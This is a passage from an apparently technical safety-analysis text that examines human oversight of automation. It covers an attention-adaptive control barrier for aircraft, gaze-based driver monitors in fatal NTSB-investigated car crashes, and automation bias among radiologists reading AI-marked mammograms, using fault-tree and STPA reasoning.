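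However, in their proof, Parwana and colleagues assumed unlimited control input, meaning that the machine can accelerate, brake or turn as hard as the formula requires. To follow the limit in the distance example, an aircraft must slow down at a rate of α times its speed. At 100 metres per second and α = 0.1, this is 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of gravity. At α = 10, it is a hundred times as much. Turning away instead of braking takes room that a loose barrier does not leave.

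Jimenez Cortes and colleagues assume that the solver can always find a solution while the aircraft is outside the zones, but this assumption occasionally failed in the simulator. They leave a formal proof over the whole range of α to later work. They also placed the ships so that the aircraft would start well away from the zones and not have to satisfy several barriers at once. In *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, Parwana and Panagou (2023) explain that several barriers combined with limits on control can leave the solver without a solution, immediately or later. They derive conditions on how α may change so that at least one command continues to satisfy all the barriers.

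These conditions matter when the barrier tightens as well as when it relaxes. An aircraft 500 metres from a zone and approaching at 100 metres per second satisfies the inequality at α = 10, but at α = 0.1 the closing speed limit is 50 metres per second. If α dropped suddenly because the operator glanced away, the aircraft would have to halve its closing speed at once. A gradual change avoids this, but leaves the barrier loose for some time after the operator has stopped watching.

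If the adaptive barrier's guarantee held in practice at every setting, there would be no safety reason to tighten the barrier for a distracted operator, and the team could use a loose one. Tightening makes sense as a precaution because the guarantee might fail, but in that case misreading the operator's attention is also a safety problem.

An alternative design avoids the search for a solution. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a barrier for an F-16 test jet that blends the desired command with one from a backup controller. The backup controller's share grows as the safety margin shrinks, until the backup has full control at the boundary. A blend is always available, but engineers first have to provide a backup controller that can keep the aircraft safe.

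### An STPA of the barrier

The following short STPA is an illustration and does not come from the Georgia Tech team. The losses are injury to the people on board, damage to the aircraft and a failed mission. The hazard is that the aircraft is inside a weapon zone, or is too close and too fast to avoid entering one.

The control loop has three controllers. The operator sets waypoints, the autopilot steers the aircraft, and the attention rule adjusts α. The display gives the operator feedback about the aircraft and the ships, and the glasses give the rule feedback about the operator. The operator's process model includes the positions of the zones and the aircraft's likely path. The rule's process model represents the operator only as attentive or not attentive.

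Two unsafe control actions are enough to show how the analysis works:

1. The attention rule relaxes the barrier while the aircraft is approaching a zone that the operator has not noticed.
2. The autopilot does not steer away when the aircraft reaches the edge of a zone.

In the central scenario for the first, the operator is busy with a ship in one corner of the map while the aircraft heads for a red circle in another. The glasses correctly detect that the operator is looking at the display, so the rule raises α as designed and the aircraft flies on at full speed. No component has failed, but the rule's process model is wrong, as the Mars Polar Lander's was.

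This scenario can also lead to the second unsafe action. When the operator finally notices the circle, the natural response is to set a new waypoint immediately. The aircraft is then flying at maximum speed at the edge of the zone, which is where the solver failed in the tests.

If the solver fails, the operator might still rescue the aircraft, but only by noticing in time. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes the group's earlier simulator study, which used moving ships and an ordinary barrier. When the solver failed in that study, the autopilot gave no warning and continued into the zone unless the participant rerouted it. An alarm for solver failure would be an obvious safeguard, but with a loose barrier it might sound too late to help.

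### Looking without seeing

The central scenario is plausible only if people often look at a display without taking in what matters on it. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so their study can't show how often this happened.

Agbeyibor and colleagues measured awareness with a question after each mission. At high task load, 70.3 percent of participants passed when they flew without a barrier, but only 44.4 percent passed with one. Their gaze did not change significantly, and they looked at the mission display just as much in both cases. If their awareness fell, the two-valued rule would not have detected it. However, the questions differed between conditions, which weakens this evidence. One example question for the high-load missions without a barrier was how many red targets appeared, whereas the example for those with a barrier was which quarter of the area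 had the fewest ships. The second question may have been harder.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with airline pilots, which Mumaw and Billman describe in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. The autopilot was in a mode that would prevent the aircraft from descending at the planned point. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure that it was in the right mode. Of the other 16, nine looked at the wrong mode and did nothing. They may not have registered the mode or may not have understood what it would do. Mumaw and Billman also note that during long periods of monitoring, pilots' minds wander while their eyes stay on the instruments.

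Drivers and radiologists can also look straight at something and fail to act on it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that 21 of 76 drivers supervising an automated car on a test track crashed into an obstacle while looking at it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists failed to report a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan, although 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

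Psychologists call the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object inattentional blindness. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, warn that many medical studies don't clearly separate it from other causes of missed objects, such as divided attention between two expected tasks. An aircraft about to enter a weapon zone is in much the same danger whatever the cause, but the cause affects the choice of safeguard. According to Hults and colleagues, standard tests of cognitive ability do little to predict who will notice an unexpected object, so using them to choose operators is unlikely to solve the problem.

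How much the person has to do also seems to matter. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues had 60 non-pilots land a simulated aircraft while a truck drove onto the runway. Eighty-five percent of those who only monitored the automation failed to notice the truck, compared with 75 percent of those who flew manually and 50 percent of those who steered while the automation controlled the speed. The study relied on what people reported afterwards, so it doesn't show how many had looked at the truck. But it suggests that an operator who only watches may be a poor backup, even with no other task to distract them.

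### What a learned estimator would add

A trained model could use much more than where the operator is looking. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a review, links different eye movements to different parts of awareness. For example, whether and how soon someone looks at an object is evidence of perception, and the path of their eyes across a scene is evidence of comprehension. A model might learn to distinguish an operator who checks each zone in turn from one who stares at a single ship, and the barrier could then loosen only for the first.

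*Will You Be Aware?* (2025) tested this kind of estimator on people performing resuscitation with guidance from an augmented-reality headset. Its neural network predicted situation awareness from eye movements with 83.0 percent accuracy. This figure would not be enough to judge the estimator for use in a barrier, because mistaking an aware operator for an unaware one wastes some time, while mistaking an unaware operator for an aware one loosens the barrier when it should be tight. An engineer would need the rate of the second mistake on its own, preferably for operators who are about to fly into a zone.

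A learned estimator would also introduce performance insufficiency. The present rule is crude, but an analyst can state exactly what it will do for any direction of gaze. A network trained on resuscitation, or even on relaxed practice flights, might misinterpret the eye movements of a tired operator on a difficult mission. Its estimates would also affect its later input, because an aircraft that flies less cautiously changes what the display shows and where the operator looks.

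*Robust control barrier function-based shared control for cognitive-physical human-robot collaboration* (2026) represents attention and trust as levels between 0 and 1 that rise and fall according to equations. One barrier keeps the robot away from obstacles. Another is meant to keep the operator's attention above a minimum with prompts or alarms, so that the system corrects low attention instead of merely adapting to it. The evidence so far comes from simulations, and the method assumes that engineers have already calibrated important parameters for the operator.

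A simpler safeguard would be to keep the barrier tight until the operator taps the nearest zone on the map. Mumaw and Billman suggest that appropriate control actions may be the best evidence of awareness, since someone who acts correctly has usually noticed and understood the situation. Operators might learn to tap without thinking, and the extra task would add to their workload, but a tap on the right zone is still better evidence of awareness than a gaze somewhere on the display.

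### What a fault tree would capture

A fault tree for the same system might have the top event "the aircraft enters a weapon zone". An AND gate beneath it would combine "the barrier does not keep the aircraft out" with "the operator does not reroute it in time".

| Scenario | Would a fault tree capture it? |
|---|---|
| The eye tracker loses the operator's eyes and the software keeps the last value, "on the display" | Yes, as a component fault |
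| The software contains the wrong settings | Yes, if the analyst includes software mistakes |
| The solver finds no command after a late waypoint | Yes, once somebody knows it can happen, though its probability depends on speed and distance |
| The barrier is still loose several seconds after the operator looks away | Probably not, because the rule is working at its intended rate |
| The operator looks at the display without taking in the zone | Only in part: "operator misses the zone" fits easily, but its effect on the barrier does not |

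Experiments with cars have produced examples of the first two. In *Adaptive automation*, which used gaze to switch a simulated car's automation on and off, the tracker sometimes lost sight of the driver's eyes. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) reported a software glitch that let drivers look away for 3 seconds, twice as long as intended, before the system classed them as distracted.

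The last row is harder because gaze links the two inputs to the AND gate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator is unaware of the zone ahead in a quarter of approaches, and that the solver fails once in 1,000 approaches with a tight barrier and once in 100 with a loose one. If the barrier were tight whenever the operator was unaware, both safeguards would fail in 1 approach in 4,000. If the operator were looking at the display every time they were unaware, the barrier would be loose and both would fail in 1 approach in 400.

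An analyst could get the right answer by drawing separate branches for aware and unaware operators, but would first have to notice the connection, and the usual advice to cut feedback loops makes it easier to overlook. The barrier may also affect the operator, if the lower scores in the earlier study reflect a real loss of awareness. In that case, an error rate from missions without a barrier would be too low for the operator's side of the tree.

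## Driver monitoring in partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the automation misses something. Many of these cars use a camera to check where the driver is looking. This check relies on the assumption that a driver whose eyes are on the windshield is paying attention. The Georgia Tech barrier relied on a similar assumption, since it loosened while the operator's eyes were on the display. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, has reconstructed three fatal crashes in enough detail to compare what the automation detected with what the person was doing.

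### A pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to drive itself, and an operator sat in the driver's seat in case it made a mistake. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the automation was active and the operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes.

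The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Fortune (2019) reported that the software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the automation to prevent the crash. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified her and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

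To cover this crash, a fault tree would have needed a basic event something like "no correct prediction in time", because "the sensors miss the pedestrian" would not have included it. The fault tree for the runway-sign detector needed "no confirmation in time" for much the same reason.

In the NTSB's preliminary report, the operator said she had been watching the self-driving system's interface and had not used either of her phones until she called for help. According to Bus and Motorcoach News, the investigators later concluded from interior video that she had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Both the interface and the phone were away from the road, so a gaze monitor could have detected that she was looking away in either case. But the camera in the test car recorded her without giving any warning. The investigators named her failure to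 watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's oversight of its operators.

### How Ford's monitor estimates attention

Ford's partial automation system, BlueCruise, monitors the driver with a camera and gives warnings. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the version in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph, as long as they keep watching the road.

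The camera sits on top of the steering column and films the driver's face. Software estimates head position and gaze direction, then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instruments, the central screen or a footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windshield.

The system then applies a fixed rule to this estimate. If the driver looks away for 5 continuous seconds, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver doesn't look back, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or a stop. Even a 0.2-second look at the windshield resets the 5-second timer.

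A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance ahead for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, with their eyes off the road 96 percent of the time. At 75 mph, the car travels about 160 metres during each look away.

Ford did not design the monitor to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it can't help while the car steers itself. Like the Georgia Tech eye tracker, the monitor can't detect whether a person has taken in what they are looking at.

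### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode, travelling at about 75 mph, hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. His blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit for driving, which may explain why he had stopped, although investigators could not establish the reason. The highway was lit and had little traffic. The Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and another driver had just steered around it.

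The Ford's automation did not brake or steer away. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph. The sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason is also dangerous. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, was switched on but did not activate. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect this generation of radar and camera systems to recognise a stationary car confidently enough to brake for it at night and at highway speed. The unit that should have stored the sensor readings recorded nothing about the crash, so it is unclear whether the sensors detected the Honda.

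The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The monitor warned him 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. In the last 5 seconds, his gaze moved as follows:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
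| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total. Each glance reset the timer, so the monitor gave no further warning and recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That total includes the look that triggered the first warning, which began slightly earlier, at 34 to 37 seconds. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's distraction, which came from relying too much on the automation. The automation's inability to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed.

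### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia. It hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota. Both of them died. This time the car stored the last two seconds of sensor data.

| Time before impact | Combined radar and camera data |
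|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle to the right, probably a car that had just swerved around the Hyundai |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | No vehicle |
| 0.4 to 0.2 seconds | A stationary vehicle, first 15 and then 8 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 |
| Less than 0.2 seconds | The system requests a collision warning |

Emergency braking requires a confidence of 5. A forward-camera image taken one second before impact shows the Hyundai about 30 metres away, but the camera system did not register a threat.

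According to the monitor, the driver looked at the windshield for the full 5 seconds before the crash, and it classified her as attentive with high confidence. But one photograph from the same camera, taken 2 seconds before the crash, shows her left hand holding a dark object that resembles a phone.

The investigators tested this in a parked Mach-E by having a driver sit in the same position and look at a phone he held at the top of the steering wheel. The monitor recorded that he was looking at the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, it correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments. The camera points up at the driver's face from the steering column, so it can't show an object between the wheel and the windshield.

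The Philadelphia driver had also been drinking. Investigators estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. They said the probable cause was that she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by the phone. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's decision to let drivers use BlueCruise without its speed-limiting feature. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

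### A monitor without a fault

Ford responded to the findings by pointing out that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism of the monitor, because the gaze estimates seem to have been roughly right in both crashes. In San Antonio, the monitor correctly registered each glance, but the rule gave a 0.2-second glance the same effect as a long look. In Philadelphia, the driver really was facing the windshield, but with a phone in the way.

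A fault tree that covers only broken parts would miss both problems. A HAZOP team would have a better chance of finding them if it wrote the intent as "warn any driver who is no longer attending to the road". The guide word "part of" could lead the team to consider a monitor that times each look away but never adds them up, and "other than" could lead it to consider a driver who is looking at something in front of the windshield. If the intent were instead "warn any driver who looks away from the windshield for 5 seconds", the monitor would have met it in both crashes.

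### Rules on driver monitoring

Europe already has stricter rules. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, a car must meet requirements for its driver monitor.

| | Ford's monitor in the 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
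| Look ahead that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected in specified positions |

The 3-second limit would have given the San Antonio driver his earlier warnings sooner, but it would not have covered his last three looks at the screen, which were all shorter than 3 seconds. The rule on repeated looks might have covered them, because his two long looks away added up to at least 10 seconds within a 30-second period and none of his last glances at the road was long enough to reset the count. It is unknown whether he had reset it earlier by looking ahead for 2 seconds between the two warnings.

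The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, in 2020 to help develop standards for driver monitors. NHTSA presented early results from its own research in November 2025. In March 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitors that add up short glances away from the road and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road.

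A US standard for emergency braking is further along. From September 2029, most new cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the standard sets no minimum reduction in speed. At 45 mph, a car that met the standard would have stopped before it reached the Hyundai in Philadelphia. At the speeds of the two crashes, it might still have hit the stationary car, though probably less hard.

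### Investigations into BlueCruise and Tesla

NHTSA also has a defects office, whose investigations can lead to recalls. WardsAuto reported that the office opened its own investigation after the two Ford crashes, and Carscoops reported that it later escalated the inquiry.

In April 2024, NHTSA closed a long investigation into Tesla's partial automation, Autopilot, after Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. It then opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked. The reports of deaths have continued. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more in November from federal records, parts of which the public can't read. (FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's more capable system, which drivers must also supervise.)

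Such reports don't establish that the automation caused a crash or that the driver was inattentive. In July 2026, the NTSB confirmed that the driver in another fatal Tesla crash had overridden the automation (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down before the car hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. A better gaze monitor might not have prevented this crash.

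Stopped vehicles remain a problem for other systems too. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 others, according to Lambert (2026), *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*.

### Does monitoring reduce risk?

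The case for cameras is strongest against the older method, which detects whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel. In a 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip but had detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds. Even a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking, and some drivers have fooled such systems by hanging a weight on the wheel. The NTSB accepts that Ford's combination of a camera and a steering sensor is an improvement.

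Shorter looks away are also probably safer. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road. After looks away of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After looks away of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. Warnings can also bring a driver's eyes back to the road. In Philadelphia, the monitor registered the driver's gaze on the road 3 seconds after its warning, although she was probably looking at her phone by the end.

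None of this evidence directly compares crashes with and without a monitor. The closest crash study that the NTSB discusses, by Cicchino (2024) at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that partial automation did not lower crash rates beyond what collision warnings and emergency braking achieved. It covered Nissan and BMW cars from model years 2013 to 2019, so it is weak evidence about newer camera systems.

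Ford's latest figure for BlueCruise is one billion hands-free miles driven, according to Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. To use that figure as evidence of safety, Ford would need a reliable count of crashes and a comparison with manual driving on the same highways. It may not have a reliable count, since it learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. The NTSB concluded that the federal database of such crashes is probably incomplete.

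Drivers may also get used to warnings. In a study of everyday driving by Mueller and colleagues (2025), which the NTSB cites, people whose cars required hands on the wheel received a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average. Warnings that frequent could easily become routine reminders to touch the wheel. Similarly, a driver might learn to satisfy a gaze monitor with a quick glance.

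### The driver as a dependent safeguard

To calculate the risk, an analyst could start with a fault tree whose top event is "the car hits a stopped vehicle in its lane". An AND gate beneath it has two inputs. M is the event that the automation does not respond to the vehicle in time, and D is the event that the driver is too inattentive to respond in time.

The figures in the following calculations are invented. Suppose that the automation misses 1 stopped vehicle in 10,000 and that drivers are inattentive 1 percent of the time. If the misses and the inattention are independent, the probability of a crash is 1 in a million for each stopped vehicle in the car's path.

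But the figure of 1 percent might come from people driving ordinary cars. If drivers are inattentive 30 percent of the time when the automation is on, the probability rises to 30 in a million. It is 30 times higher, even though the automation is as good as before. For this tree, the AND gate's general formula is

P(crash) = P(M) × P(D | M)

where both probabilities are for driving with the automation on. P(D | M) is the probability that the driver is inattentive when the automation has missed a vehicle. An analyst who uses the driver's overall rate of inattention, P(D), underestimates the risk by a factor of P(D | M) / P(D).

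Even 30 percent could be too low, because the automation may tend to miss vehicles when drivers are least attentive. Radar and camera systems are worse at recognising stopped cars at night. Drivers on a quiet highway don't expect a stopped car, and research cited by the NTSB suggests that they pay less attention when the road seems safe. Suppose a tenth of stopped vehicles are on quiet roads at night.

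| | Quiet roads at night | All other roads | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stopped vehicles | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Automation misses the vehicle | 5.5 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Driver is inattentive | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| Crash | 412.5 in a million | 12.5 in a million | 52.5 in a million |

The overall rates are still 1 in 10,000 and 30 percent, but the probability of a crash is now 52.5 in a million instead of 30. Nearly four fifths of the risk comes from a tenth of the encounters.

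The real difference between conditions could be much larger. Ford's statement to the investigators implies that, at night and highway speed, the probability that a 2022 Mach-E fails to brake for a stationary car is not small. If that probability is close to 1, the AND gate offers almost no protection beyond the driver, and the probability of a crash is roughly the probability that the driver is inattentive.

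### The monitor as a third safeguard

A driver monitor adds a third input to the AND gate. Let F mean that the monitor does not restore the driver's attention in time. The formula becomes

P(crash) = P(M) × P(D | M) × P(F | M and D)

Suppose that the monitor works for 95 percent of drivers who take one long look away, but never helps those who glance back and forth, look at a phone in front of the windshield or daydream. If the second group makes up 40 percent of inattentive drivers, the monitor fails for 43 percent of all inattentive drivers, and the probability of a crash falls from 52.5 to about 22.6 in a million. An analyst who assumed that the monitor fails for only 5 percent of all inattentive drivers would calculate a probability of about 2.6 in a million. The risk is almost nine times as high as that.

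The timing of the warning also matters. In the Philadelphia crash, the bend and slope of the road limited the driver's view of the Hyundai to about 160 metres, or 5 seconds at 71 mph. The monitor's timer also lasts 5 seconds, so a driver who looked down just as the Hyundai came into view would have received the first warning at about the moment of impact. At the speed limit of 45 mph, covering the same distance would have taken 7.9 seconds, leaving almost 3 seconds after the warning.

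Speed can therefore weaken all three safeguards. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control no longer responds to stationary vehicles, and emergency braking becomes less reliable. The driver has less time to react, and the car is closer to the hazard when the monitor issues its warning. An analyst could represent this in the tree by calculating the risk separately for several speed ranges. Alcohol affects fewer parts of the system, but it makes the driver less attentive in a way that this monitor does not detect.

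The probabilities can also change as the automation improves. The NTSB cites research by Reagan and colleagues (2025) in which drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a later system that could steer for longer without a break than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer. If an improvement halves the number of vehicles that the automation misses, but drivers are twice as likely to be inattentive when it misses one, the product of the formula's first two terms stays the same.

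## Radiologists reading scans marked by AI

The calculations for partly automated cars used invented figures for how often drivers are inattentive when the automation misses a stopped vehicle. Breast screening has real data on how often a similar failure occurs, in which a radiologist misses a cancer that the AI has also missed. Biopsies and later check-ups reveal which women had cancer, and researchers can show the same images to the same radiologists with and without the AI's result.

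A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. The radiologist who reads it either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that lead to a recall, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the radiologist clears. European programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

### Marks, scores and triage

A mark, such as a circle around a small mass, draws the radiologist's eye to one place. A score for the whole examination changes what the radiologist expects to find, and triage determines how many radiologists read the examination.

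The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) combined all of these, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Its software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software marked suspicious places only on examinations that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to read the images before turning on the marks.

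Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists, expecting low scores to prevent unnecessary recalls and high scores to make radiologists more alert. This works well when the score is right. But if the software gives an examination with cancer a score of 3, it does not mark the cancer, the radiologist expects a healthy breast, and no second radiologist reads the examination. The software's mistake is then a common cause that weakens the first reading and removes the second.

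Marks can also draw attention away from the rest of the image. Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms (Hall, 2025). AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that with AI, the radiologists spent more time on the regions the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient as long as the cancer is in a flagged region.

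### Experiments with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

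| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A rating can be wrong without changing whether the woman is recalled, so these are not rates of missed cancer. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly on their own.

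*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the figure that a hazard analyst needs. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 examinations without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it, so their median miss rate rose from 29 to 61 percent.

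The readers also made fewer fixations per second when they read these cancers with AI (0.44 instead of 0.47). In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation, which seems too small to explain why misses doubled. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. If so, an eye tracker would be a poor way to detect the problem in a clinic.

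In 14 examinations of healthy women, the AI marked something harmless, yet the readers' specificity rose from 21 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, so they weren't simply copying the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these examinations, in which the marks had suspicion scores of only 10 and 35 percent. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. They may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Everyone read without AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the AI's effect from other changes between the rounds.

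Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar pattern in a larger set of 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. Two radiologists read each examination, and a pair of radiologists discussed any that either reader had flagged. When the radiologists repeated the process with AI, sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 percent and specificity rose from 67 to 86 percent. With AI, they caught 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had caught. They were more likely to drop a correct suspicion if the signs of cancer were subtle.

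Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, a radiologist's general threshold for recall moves towards the AI's, which may be useful if the AI's threshold is well chosen. In the second, a radiologist makes additional mistakes by trusting particular wrong AI results, which has no such benefit.

### How often readers catch the AI's misses

A study can separate the AI's influence from the difficulty of the cancers if radiologists also read scans without the AI. In *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025) had 26 radiologists read 150 examinations, 30 of which showed cancer. Without the AI, the radiologists missed 30.8 percent of the cancers on average. The AI missed five of the 30, or 16.7 percent. If these misses were independent, a radiologist and the AI would both miss the same 5.1 percent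 of the cancers on average.

Brancato and colleagues then paired each radiologist's unaided readings with the AI's and counted a cancer as found if either had flagged it. These pairs missed 8.2 percent of cancers, which is 49 percent of the AI's own miss rate of 16.7 percent. So radiologists who hadn't seen the AI's result still missed about half of the cancers it missed, because some cancers are hard for both to detect.

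When the radiologists could see the AI's result, they missed 15.5 percent of all cancers. If they accepted every cancer the AI had flagged, all their misses were among the five it had not flagged, and they missed 93 percent of those. This figure is an upper limit, because if they sometimes dismissed a correct mark, some of their misses were among the flagged cancers instead. The same reasoning gives upper limits for Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study.

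| Study | Cancers the AI missed | Also missed by readers who had not seen its result | Also missed by readers who had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | 14 | 29% | 61% |
| Brancato and colleagues | 5 | 49% | At most 93% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues (two readers and a discussion) | 118 | At most 61% | At most 81% |

The rates depend heavily on which cancers the AI missed and how visible they were. With only five or 14 such cancers, a few unusual ones could change them considerably. An analyst could use the table to choose a plausible range, but shouldn't treat 61 percent as a constant of human behaviour.

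### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in an actual screening programme to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. The figures below come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and the final results in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

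| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase them by more than 20 percent, and it succeeded. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings.

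The radiologists often overruled the AI when it suspected cancer. They were told to recall women whose examinations were in the top 1 percent for risk, except for obvious false alarms, but recalled only 38.9 percent of them. This shows that they could reject the AI's false alarms. Whether they could also catch cancers it missed has to be judged from what they did when scores were low.

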